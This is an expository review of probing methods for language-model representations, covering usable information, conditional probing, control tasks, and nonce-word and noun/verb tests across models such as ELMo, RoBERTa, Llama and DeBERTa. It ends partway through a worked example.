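Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions that someone is allowed to use for prediction. All linear probes form one such family. The uncertainty that remains about the tag $T$ is then

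$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](t)\right]$$

where $f[r](t)$ is the probability that the function $f$ gives to the correct tag $t$ after reading the vector $r$. The symbol $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that the family can reach or approach, so this is the cross-entropy of the best probe in the family. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

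$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the uncertainty when the same family has no input to read. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

Xu and colleagues also require the family to include functions that ignore the input. A linear probe can ignore it by setting its weights to zero. This requirement guarantees that an extra input never makes the best prediction worse, so usable information can't be negative. However, an estimate of usable information can be negative if the probe overfits.

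An encrypted document shows why the definition has to include the probe family. The encrypted text has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A linear probe can extract a good deal about the topic from the plain text but almost nothing from the encrypted text. If the family includes the decryption function, the two texts are equally informative. How much the encrypted text reveals therefore depends on the family, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as relative to an observer.

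Decryption increases usable information even though, by the data processing inequality, no computation can increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses usable information to test datasets, explains that the two are consistent because decryption makes existing information more usable without creating any.

Hewitt and colleagues view BERT's processing of a sentence in the same way. They accept Pimentel and colleagues' theorem and add the example that giving every sentence an arbitrary whole number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT's vectors do, though the vectors are clearly more useful. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing," whereas Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe reveals nothing about a representation.

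They then extend the definition to cover a reader who already has the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R)$$

Conditional probing estimates this quantity if the score is cross-entropy instead of accuracy. In the toy corpus, knowing the word leaves 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the property. The contextual code and the exception code each remove all of that uncertainty, and the type-class code removes none.

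It follows from the definitions that the conditional result exceeds the subtracted one by

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid B, R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to T \mid R)$$

This measures the type-level information that the baseline can still add for a probe that already has the representation, because the representation has lost that information or made it hard to read.

### ELMo and RoBERTa measured again

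Hewitt and Liang had suggested that ELMo's first layer might be better than the second for tagging only because it makes the word easier to access. Hewitt and colleagues tested this in 2021 with linear probes, using each network's own input layer as the baseline. They probed for coarse part of speech (17 tags), finer English part-of-speech tags, dependency labels, named entities (such as people and places), and whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. The table gives their results for ELMo in bits.

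| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

When both probes also have the word, the first layer's lead on coarse tags falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02. By the identity above, the word vectors can still add 0.02 bits to a probe on the first layer and 0.04 to a probe on the second. So about half of the second layer's deficit came from type-level information that a linear probe could no longer extract there. Hewitt and Liang's suggestion was partly right, but the first layer still stays ahead.

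"Half" is approximate, because the figures are rounded to a hundredth of a bit. The sentiment results also show some estimation error, because the conditional figure at the first layer (0.17) is lower than the subtracted one (0.18), which would be impossible with ideal probes. The remaining lead on fine tags is only 0.01 bits, so it may not be real.

The 0.20 bits at the second layer matter more for the dispute over emergent properties than the difference between the layers, because they directly measure what that layer adds to the word vectors. A fall in control accuracy can't show this. If ELMo's word vectors leave about as much uncertainty as fastText did in Pimentel and colleagues' English data (0.39 bits), the second layer removes about half of it, though the two studies used different texts and probes.

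RoBERTa-base has twelve layers above its input layer, so it gives a fuller picture of how information changes with depth. When measured by subtracting the input layer's score, part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing, which gives both probes the input layer, shows that only the information the input layer also provides declines, while the rest persists into deeper layers. For dependency labels, conditioning makes the layers more alike. For named entities and sentiment, it does not change the pattern.

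### Where the added information first appears

An obvious explanation for the RoBERTa result is that deeper layers specialise in words with an unusual tag, such as *walk* used as a noun. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, tested this on seven BERT models, each in a different language. They trained probes with 64 hidden units on tagged sentences and measured accuracy separately for tokens that had their word's most frequent tag and tokens that didn't.

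Conditional scores peaked deeper than subtracted ones. Between subtracted and conditional scores, the average peak moved from layer 3.6 to layer 7.3 for the usual tags, and from 6.1 to 7.6 for the unusual tags. If unusual tags explained why information persists in deeper layers, their conditional gains should peak later than those for the usual tags, but in four of the seven models they peaked earlier. The small difference in the conditional averages is due to the Turkish model, where the unusual tags peaked at layer 11 and the usual ones at layer 3. In English BERT, the gain on unusual tags also fell more steeply with depth than the gain on usual ones.

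This is good evidence against the obvious explanation, although the location of a peak is a crude measure. The word vectors already predict most of the usual tags, so the gains on those tags are small, and the layer where a small gain peaks can easily be due to chance.

Kunz and Kuhlmann also changed the baseline from the input layer to the layer immediately below, to find out where each piece of information first becomes available. If $l_i$ is the vector at layer $i$, the gain at that layer is

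$$\text{accuracy}([l_i; l_{i-1}]) - \text{accuracy}(l_{i-1})$$

For unusual tags, the largest gain came at the first layer in five models and at the second layer in the other two. On average, the first three layers accounted for 77 per cent of the sum of positive gains across all twelve layers. For finding a word's head in the sentence, their share was 67 per cent.

A network can obtain information in the first layer that draws on neighbouring words and keep it in later layers, so a conditional gain at layer 10 doesn't mean that layer 10 computed anything new. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most useful features for these tasks are "surprisingly shallow", which fits their earlier suggestion that probes may succeed by recognising neighbours. They also warn that the patterns varied considerably among the seven models.

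### Combinations that a linear probe misses

A linear probe on a joined vector adds separate contributions from the word and the representation, so it can't weight the representation differently for different words. This doesn't matter in the toy corpus, because *walk* is the only ambiguous word and the exception code always indicates "noun".

Suppose 5 of the 30 tokens of *dog* were verbs, as in *to dog someone's steps*, and the exception code marked them too. The mark would have to raise the noun score for *walk* and lower it for *dog*. A linear probe must give the mark the same effect for every word, so at best it corrects the 8 cases of *walk* and reaches 95 per cent. A probe with a hidden layer could reach 100. The contextual code would still let a linear probe reach 100, because its symbols stand for the tags.

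The same problem arises in Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of a board game in which players flip each other's discs. *How High Is 0.6?* tested linear probes that were already told who placed each disc, but not which discs were flipped. When the labels for each square were black, white and empty, adding the model's vectors lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. When the labels were the current player's disc, the opponent's disc and empty, adding the vectors raised accuracy by 18 points.

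Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the model's vectors did contain the board state in the first test. But the conversion reverses on every turn, and a linear probe can't make that switch. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way may have high mutual information with it but little usable information about it.

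A larger probe solves this problem, but as the family of probes grows towards all possible functions, the result approaches Pimentel and colleagues' true gain, which is the same for BERT and for a random copy. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property, to be justified on other grounds, and don't recommend a particular one. A conditional gain is then evidence for that hypothesis. If the gain is zero, the information may be absent or stored in another form.

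### The choice of baseline

Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* presents the method as a way to exclude whatever a chosen baseline explains. The result therefore depends on how well the baseline represents the word. ELMo's input layer identifies the word, but a linear probe can't necessarily read every fact about the word from it. A text has many more word types than a vector has numbers, so the probe can't tag each type independently. If a higher layer only rearranged the word vectors to make nouns and verbs easier to separate, a linear probe could improve without using any context, and the conditional gain would be positive.

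This could account for some of ELMo's 0.20 bits. A baseline with a separate symbol for every word would rule it out for words in the training data, because a linear probe can learn any tag for any symbol. But the representation could still outperform the baseline on new words by reflecting their endings.

A weak baseline can also make a representation look more useful than it is. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much a model's internal vectors help detect its wrong answers when the detector already has information from the model's output. Removing some of that output information could increase the gain from the vectors while making the complete detector worse. The paper recommends reporting the gain together with the scores for the baseline, the representation and the two combined.

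A claim about learning would need an even stricter baseline, because random layers also improve on word vectors. Joining ELMo's second layer to Proj0, the untrained contextualiser, would test what the trained layers add beyond trained word vectors and random mixing.

The size of the gain also depends on how much the baseline leaves unexplained. The contextual code adds 8 points in the toy corpus and would add none in a corpus without *walk*. *How High Is 0.6?* shows this in small networks that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Their task requires judging how precise the studies are together, and the baseline was the sampling error reported for each study. On new data, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 of the variance, and the most that a linear probe could gain from the full data fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The networks' vectors supplied about 95 per cent of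 the available gain in both cases, so the smaller gain does not show that the representation failed.

Researchers seem to have made little use of conditional probing for parts of speech in newer language models. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) probes each layer by itself and infers that a property is encoded there if a classifier recovers it. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) estimates usable information layer by layer, but it measures information about the correct answer to a question.

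Conditioning on the word also excludes what many researchers would count as knowledge of grammar. Hewitt argues that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict." By that standard, a network that learned from plain text to group *eat* with *walk* knows something about verbs. But once the probe has the word, the type-class code adds no usable information, because usable information is defined by the best probe in the family, however many labelled examples it takes to find that probe. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that the grouping helps mainly when labels are scarce. Voita and Titov's description length measures this advantage, and Hewitt and colleagues note that researchers could combine it with conditional probing.

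## Whether word identity fades in deeper layers

Hewitt and Liang's argument about emergent properties requires a layer from which a probe cannot easily identify words but can still tag them about as well as from earlier layers. A probe could still identify 73 per cent of words from ELMo's second layer, so that layer met the first condition only in part. In newer models, whether word identity fades depends on the model, the layer and the kind of probe.

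Word identity can become harder to read in deeper layers, but it almost surely doesn't disappear. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost surely get different vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* demonstrates this for the last layer of GPT-2. The method adjusts artificial input vectors until the vectors the network produces from them match the observed ones. It recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token texts exactly, and 97.5 per cent when it considered more candidates for each token. But the method has to run the network, which a probe can't do. The emergent-properties argument is about what a probe can read, so these recoveries don't refute it.

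### The dip in the middle

Rizwan and colleagues trained a separate probe at each layer to name the input token. The probe first applies a linear map to the vector $h$. It then compares the result with the model's input embedding $e_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and picks the one that points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_v \frac{(Wh + b)\cdot e_v}{\lVert Wh + b\rVert\,\lVert e_v\rVert}$$

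$W$ starts as the identity matrix and $b$ as zero, and a weak penalty helps keep $W$ close to its starting value. The probe's accuracy measures how well a single linear map can turn a layer's vectors back into the input embeddings. An ordinary linear probe has separate weights for every token, so it might succeed where this one fails. A high score is therefore better evidence that a layer retains word identity than a low score is that the layer has lost it.

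Rizwan and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models that other developers had trained to embed whole texts. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest in roughly the middle half of the network. It partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the output. They present these results only as curves, without exact percentages. They link the final drop to the model's training objective, which for most of these models is to predict the next token.

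Token identity becomes harder to read in a network's middle layers, then easier again after them. This is partly why Rizwan and colleagues warn against the common description of networks as moving smoothly from the form of words in early layers to their meaning in later ones. Performance on several kinds of task that test the meaning of a text, such as classification and retrieval, also dipped in the middle layers, so meaning doesn't replace word form there.

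They also compared sentences such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" with a paraphrase and with a near-copy that replaces *inside* with *outside*. A layer passes this test if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the near-copy. Failures were most common in the layers where tokens were hardest for a linear probe to identify. Shared words can therefore strongly affect a layer's vectors even if a linear probe struggles to identify them.

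This study has no part-of-speech probe, so it can't show whether tagging stays accurate once word identity is lost. Its closest test is a linear probe trained to distinguish 1,000 word senses in two versions of Gemma 3 12B. That probe's accuracy also dipped in the middle layers and then partly recovered. This would happen if the probe relied on word identity and predicted each word's usual sense, but it would also happen if all information became harder to read linearly in those layers.

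### Base forms fade more than inflections

Li and Subramani probed the same layers for a word's inflection and its dictionary form, so their results compare a grammatical property with something close to word identity. Their English data were 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives from GUM, a treebank that covers many genres.

The table gives the percentage of words that the linear probes labelled correctly at five depths, from the input (0%) to the last layer (100%). Control accuracy is the accuracy on real inflections minus the reported selectivity.

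| Model | Task | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base form | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| | Control task | 87.1 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 46.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Base form | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| | Inflection | 93.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| | Control task | 80.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 43.6 |
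| DeBERTa-v3-Large | Base form | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| | Inflection | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| | Control task | 66.0 | 51.1 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 27.4 |

In all the English models, inflection accuracy was about 90 per cent or higher at every depth. Base-form accuracy was always lower at the last layer than at the input, by anywhere from 7 points in OLMo-2 7B to 60 in DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions like BERT.

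Li and Subramani summarise this as lexical identity weakening with depth, which describes BERT, GPT-2 and DeBERTa well. But in Gemma 2, base-form accuracy drops by 25 points, recovers by 10 and then drops again. In OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5, it also recovers after a low point in the middle layers. Rizwan and colleagues found the same pattern with a different probe and different text, so the dip is unlikely to be a quirk of either method.

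The two tasks aren't equally hard, since there are thousands of base forms but only eight inflections. Li and Subramani acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

They also probed saved copies of OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B from different stages of training. Inflection accuracy was already high in the earliest copies, while base-form accuracy fell as training continued. Training therefore seems to cause some of the fading, though the results don't show that grammatical information replaced what was lost.

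### When a larger probe can still read the word

Li and Subramani also trained probes with 64 hidden units. If such a probe does much better than a linear one, the layer still contains information about the word that a linear probe can't read. Halfway through Qwen2.5 1.5B, the linear probe identified 61.0 per cent of base forms and the larger probe identified 90.1 per cent. For BERT-Base at the same depth, the figures were 66.5 and 80.8 per cent. An argument that a linear probe can't use word identity in these layers might therefore not apply to a slightly larger probe.

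At the last layer, the difference is often reversed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the larger probe scored 56.8 per cent and the linear one 74.9 per cent. On GPT-2 Small, they scored 7.5 and 53.0 per cent. The information must be there, since the linear probe found it. The larger probe has to distinguish thousands of base forms using only 64 hidden units, and its training may also have gone badly.

The paper reports that the accuracy of linear probes on Turkish base forms drops to about 25 per cent, but the lowest linear score in its Turkish table is 53 per cent. Only the larger probes dropped to about 25 per cent.

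Li and Subramani compare the two probes by selectivity, which is usually higher for the linear probe, and conclude that the other probe's extra capacity mostly captures memorised associations. The difference in accuracy matters more for the emergent-properties argument, which concerns whether a probe can recognise the word.

### Networks also assemble words

Word identity can be easier to read in a later layer than at the input. Llama 3.1 splits about 36 per cent of the English words in this corpus into fragments. For these words, Li and Subramani used the vector of the last fragment, which contains no information about the earlier fragments until the network has mixed it in.

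The effect is large in languages whose words a model splits into pieces more often. In Qwen2.5 7B, a linear probe identified 31.5 per cent of Russian base forms at the input and 96.0 per cent a quarter of the way through the network. Accuracy then fell to 69.6 per cent at the last layer. German followed the same pattern, at 48.0, 94.2 and 65.1 per cent.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which models received text as single characters and their internal vectors came to resemble the input embeddings of the whole tokens those characters would normally form. The highest recovery score at any layer ranged from 51.1 to 96.8 across models and datasets.

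A probe for the input token can therefore show that a fragment becomes harder to decode while the whole word becomes easier to decode. Fragments also complicate comparisons with the input layer. Llama's inflection accuracy rises by 6 points in the first quarter of the network, but some of that gain may come from joining fragments rather than from the rest of the sentence. DeBERTa splits only 2.2 per cent of words and still gains 4.3 points, so joining fragments probably doesn't explain all of its gain.

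### Random labels fade faster than words

Hewitt and Liang treat control accuracy as a measure of how well a probe can use word identity. In Llama 3.1 8B, control accuracy falls by 42 points in the first quarter of the network, so by that measure the probe loses about half of its ability to use the word. But base-form accuracy falls by only 7 points, which shows that the word is still mostly readable.

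Both measurements can be right, because the probes differ in size. The base-form probe has separate weights for every base form. The control probe has only eight sets of weights, one for each label, and has to fit thousands of arbitrary assignments with them. This probably becomes harder when the same word has a different vector in every sentence. The inflection probe is the same size as the control probe, so the control result is good evidence that it hasn't memorised an arbitrary label for every word. It could still use less arbitrary facts about word types, such as the ending *-ed*.

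Li and Subramani also ran a control task for base forms, which assigns each word form a random base form. In Chinese, the linear probes did almost exactly as well on these random labels as on the real ones, within 0.3 points. This is expected because the Chinese corpus has 11,237 word forms and 11,184 base forms, so nearly every word form has its own base form, and assigning base forms at random changes very little.

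In Russian, where 59,830 forms share 20,943 base forms, linear selectivity reached 22 points in Qwen2.5 7B. It can rise there because the real labels, unlike the random ones, group related forms together. Selectivity on this task is therefore a better measure of how similar the vectors for *walk* and *walked* are than of whether a probe can recognise either word.

### Parts of speech in Llama's features

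Researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vector as a few active features, because a feature is often easier to interpret than a number in the original vector. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, Bondielli and colleagues found that such features gave the same tagging accuracy as the input embeddings. Macro F1, which gives rare tags as much weight as common ones, shows the same tie. It was 78 for both the features and the embeddings, 84 for the original layer-30 vectors and 42 for the random labels. (The paper's text gives 97 for the features, but its table has 78.)

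Bondielli and colleagues also looked for a small set of features that would be enough for tagging. For each tag, they ranked features by how strongly a probe associated them with it. They then took the fewest top-ranked features such that at least one was active on 95 per cent of the words with that tag. They combined the groups for all 17 tags and trained a new classifier on this set alone, at three depths:

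| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Features in the set | Tagging accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 530 | 87 |
| 15 | 501 | 88 |
| 30 | 498 | 87 |

Tagging accuracy barely changes with depth. But Bondielli and colleagues report the random-label control only for layer 30, so their results can't show whether word identity fades in deeper layers.

Li and Subramani help fill this gap with figures from the same treebank and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe identified about 75 per cent or more of base forms at all five depths. Tagging accuracy holds in Llama, but the word also remains readable, so the premise of the argument for emergent properties, that word identity fades, does not hold there.

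Accuracy rises from 88 per cent with the embeddings to 92 per cent with the original layer-30 vectors, which is better evidence that the network adds something. Bondielli and colleagues used the first fragment of each word, and Llama processes text from left to right, so that fragment's vector can't contain information about the fragments that follow. The gain must come from either the earlier text or a rearrangement of the embedding that makes tags easier to separate, but the comparison doesn't show which.

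Bondielli and colleagues use "emergent" in their title but don't define it either. They mainly use it to describe how the information is arranged, with a part of speech emerging when several features are combined. No single feature stands for nouns, for example, and covering 95 per cent of nouns took 34 features at layer 30. The groups of features also overlap, with 12 per cent of the 498 features serving more than one tag.

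A category could be emergent in this sense even if each feature in its group responded to a single word. The probe that chose the groups was also trained on labelled tags, so the labels helped group those features. Hewitt and Liang need a stronger sense of "emergent", in which the structure is already in the representation.

### Where the argument has force

The emergent-properties argument is weakest for the largest models that Li and Subramani tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B, linear probes still identified between 75 and 78 per cent of base forms at the last layer. Inflection accuracy was at least 95 per cent, but a probe could have achieved much of that by using word identity.

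DeBERTa's last layer provides much better evidence that word identity can fade while inflection remains. The linear probe identified 30.9 per cent of base forms there, and the larger probe only 31.8 per cent. The linear probe was 27.4 per cent accurate on the control task but 95.5 per cent accurate on inflection. A probe that recalled a memorised label for each word could not have done this. This also fits the conditional probing results for RoBERTa, where information available from the input layer declined with depth and the rest lasted longer.

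But a representation could lose the rest of the word and keep only its ending. A code that recorded whether a word ends in *-s*, *-ed* or *-ing* would predict most inflections well but be nearly useless for identifying base forms, and it would contain nothing about the sentence. DeBERTa's result therefore rules out something like the identity code, but not the type-class code. Distinguishing the type-class code from a contextual one would require words that have the same form in different grammatical functions, such as *walk* in *to walk* and *they walk*. Li and Subramani say they did not examine these cases.

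## Tests on unseen words, invented words and one word in two uses

Random-label controls estimate how well a probe could memorise words, and conditional probing gives the word to both of the probes it compares. Researchers can also check whether a probe still tags words correctly when a memorised list wouldn't help. Such a list has no entry for a word that never appeared in training, and it can't separate the noun *walk* from the verb *walk* because it has a single entry for both.

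### Words that the probe has not seen

Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, trained networks to translate French into Italian, German or English, and probed them for the gender, number and tense of French words. They also checked how much a probe could memorise. They gave one label to a random half of the vocabulary and another to the rest, then trained classifiers to predict the label from the networks' word embeddings. A linear classifier scored 86 per cent and a non-linear one 98 per cent, where chance was 50 per cent. Hewitt and Liang introduced the same kind of test a year later and called it a control task.

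Bisazza and Tump split the 30,000-word vocabulary at random into two halves to stop the classifiers from memorising words. They trained each classifier only on words from one half and tested it only on words from the other, repeating this with five different splits. Classifiers using word embeddings did no better on gender, number or tense than always predicting the most common label, even for frequent words. Classifiers using the recurrent states, which the network computes from the words in context, did clearly better on all three. Bisazza and Tump concluded that these networks capture the three features only in context, and not as facts about word types.

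The result is less clear than it looks, because the researchers left out every word that was ambiguous for the feature being tested. *Arbres* ("trees"), for example, is always plural, so its number is clear without the sentence. If a probe can recover the plural from the recurrent state for *arbres* but not from the embedding, the information most likely comes from a nearby word such as *les*, the plural article. A probe that had learned to detect *les* in the vector of any noun would pass this test, because a noun missing from the probe's training data can still appear next to words that were in it.

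The split also has a leak. The held-out words still occur in the training sentences, next to the words that the classifier trains on, and their identities can affect those words' vectors. Rosa, Musil and Mareček (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, raised this problem and proposed splitting the sentences instead:

1. Divide the training sentences at random into two halves, and train the probe on one of them.
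2. Count a word as seen if it occurs only in that half, and as unseen if it occurs only in the other. Ignore words that occur in both.
3. Run the probe on separate test sentences, and compare its accuracy on seen and unseen words.

In an ordinary test set, the words missing from the training data are mostly rare, so they make a poor comparison with words the probe has seen. Here the words are split into halves at random, so seen and unseen words are about equally common. If the probe doesn't memorise words, it should do equally well on both.

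Rosa and colleagues tested the method with part-of-speech probes on a network that translates Czech into English. The table shows accuracy on seen words, then on unseen words, with the gap in brackets. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two accuracies shown.

| Vectors and probe | 50 training sentences | 1,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, linear | 98.5 / 74.3 (24.1) | 97.0 / 82.8 (14.2) | 93.5 / 88.0 (5.4) |
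| Word embeddings, one hidden layer | 98.5 / 76.6 (21.8) | 97.7 / 89.8 (7.9) | 98.4 / 94.2 (4.1) |
| Output states, linear | 90.5 / 87.3 (3.3) | 94.7 / 93.9 (0.8) | 95.8 / 95.9 (0.0) |
| Output states, one hidden layer | 97.7 / 93.3 (4.4) | 96.8 / 94.9 (1.9) | 97.7 / 96.1 (1.6) |

The output states are the contextual vectors at the end of the network's encoder, the part that reads the Czech sentence. With a linear probe on these, the gap falls from 3.3 points to nothing, though the 3.3 is uncertain because accuracy on unseen words had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over the ten repetitions. On the word embeddings, the linear probe's gap falls from 24.1 points to 5.4, because accuracy drops on the words the probe has seen and rises on the others. The probe can fit each word separately when it has few to learn, but with many thousands it presumably has to use patterns that words share,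 which would explain both changes.

This can be true even though Hewitt and Liang found that training on fewer sentences could make a probe more selective. With fewer training sentences, more of the test words are new, so control accuracy falls even if the probe memorises every word in its training data. Selectivity then rises while the probe depends more on memory for the words seen in training.

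The method mostly tests rare words. If a word occurs in $n$ training sentences, the chance that all of them fall into the unseen half is about $(1/2)^n$, so a word that occurs in ten sentences counts as unseen about once in a thousand splits. A gap of zero therefore shows nothing about common words like *the* or *walk*, which a probe has the most opportunity to memorise. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming for common nouns and verbs. They argue that rare words matter most anyway, because a general category is more useful to a network for words that are rare in its training data.

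The bias also changes with the amount of data. In 50 sentences, a fairly common word may occur only once and so be included in the test, while in 30,000 sentences only rare words are included. The columns of the table are therefore based on different sets of words, which may explain some of the fall in the gap.

A high score on unseen words doesn't require any context. The probe with one hidden layer tagged 94.2 per cent of unseen words correctly from the embeddings alone, compared with 96.1 per cent from the output states. The embeddings must group words by class, as a type-class code does, and the unseen-word test can't tell such a code from one that uses the sentence. (The French embeddings failed on gender, number and tense, which are different properties, so the two studies don't conflict.)

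Both studies used networks that treat each word as a single unit, so their vectors can't reflect how a word is spelled. Most language models now split unfamiliar words into fragments, which makes the test easier to pass. A probe that has memorised "verb" for a final fragment *-ing* can tag many unseen words that end in it. Rosa and colleagues leave it to the researcher to decide whether memorised fragments are a problem. They clearly are a problem if the question is what the network encodes, because the list of endings would be in the probe.

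### Invented words

Invented words are a stricter test, because the network hasn't seen them either. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) took test sentences from an English treebank and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with made-up words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They had 1,361 made-up forms with regular English endings. Each took the place of a word that had the same detailed part-of-speech tag, so the correct analysis of the sentence stayed the same.

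They probed the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for the grammatical links between words, not for parts of speech. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences. The perceptron probe predicts the links in a sentence, and its score is the percentage it gets right. The structural probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words, and its score is the correlation between its ranking of these distances and the true ranking.

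On the invented words, the perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 points across the three models. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than with a baseline of fastText vectors and word positions. The structural probe did worse. It was compared with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53 per cent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell by 77 per cent. GPT-2 scored 0.580, which is lower than the 0.584 for linking each word to the next one.

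Hall Maudslay and Cotterell think the probes had been relying partly on meaning. In real text, knowing that dogs are likely to bark helps, whatever the grammar of the sentence. They don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the fault may lie with the probe. Its training sentences were all meaningful, so nothing in training discouraged it from using meaning. A fairer test would also train the probe on invented words, but they didn't have enough.

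The drop might also come from the words being unfamiliar. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) used a simple classifier to tell real words from nonwords by the vectors that Llama 2 7B computed for them. The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers but separated the two groups almost completely between layers 6 and 20. If BERT and RoBERTa also represent nonwords differently, a probe trained on real words would receive vectors unlike any in its training data when tested on nonwords. Its accuracy could then fall even if the network had analysed the sentence correctly.

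Replacing words with other real words avoids this problem. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, did this in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, swapping each content word for one that appears elsewhere in the same grammatical surroundings. Native speakers judged between 73 and 87 per cent of a sample of the resulting English, French and German sentences to be grammatical, far more than with an earlier method. Probes for grammatical links did worse on the nonsense sentences than on the originals but kept most of their performance. This suggests that the probes don't depend mainly on meaning, but they could still depend on word identity. Every word in Chomsky's nonsense sentence *colourless green ideas sleep furiously*, for example, is a real word with its usual tag, so looking up each word's tag works as well as it does in an ordinary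 sentence.

A probe can't have memorised labels for invented words, but it can still use other cues. In *the dack blicks the norp*, the two articles and the ending *-s* are enough to show which word is the verb. Word order also helps, since most grammatical links are short. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, studied two linear probes for grammatical links on Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The probes were more likely to link words that were closer together. In simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

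They also found that accuracy hardly depended on how predictable the words were in context. This is slight evidence that improbable wording doesn't explain the Jabberwocky result, though a made-up word is a much more extreme case than an unexpected real one.

The most important result here is BERT's remaining lead of 20.4 points over the fastText baseline. FastText builds its vectors partly from fragments of spelling, so the baseline has some access to word endings, and it is also given each word's position. Neither these cues nor a lookup of the replaced words easily explains a lead that large. BERT must be adding information from the rest of the sentence, but that could be a grammatical analysis or just a record of nearby words.

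*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) creates artificial words by taking a reserved token that never appeared in the model's training data and giving it an embedding statistically close to those of real words. The experiment varies only the part of the embedding that tracks whether a word begins with a vowel sound. When the model had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the token, its preference for *an* over *a* changed accordingly, on average over 500 artificial words. The model can't have memorised an article for a token it had never seen. The study covers sounds and measures the model's own output instead of a probe's, but a similar method could give a part-of-speech probe unseen words that have no endings or odd fragments.

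### One word in two uses

The most direct way to rule out word identity as a cue is to keep the word the same. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 78 word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in a set of English treebanks, counting *walk* and *walking* as separate forms. They also collected 49 nouns that occur at least ten times as a subject and ten times as an object. They studied three sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on a large general collection of text, and three sizes of BabyLM, trained on about as much language as a child might encounter.

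They split a word's representation into parts. First they average the vectors for each word in each class, for example all the vectors for *walk* as a noun. They write this average as $M[i,c]$ for word $i$ in class $c$, and divide it up as

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The word component $\alpha(i)$ is what *walk* shares across its two uses, and the class component $\beta(c)$ is what all the nouns, or all the verbs, share. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is the remainder, which is specific to *walk* as a noun.

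A made-up example with vectors of only one number shows the calculation:

| | As noun | As verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| run | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 5 |

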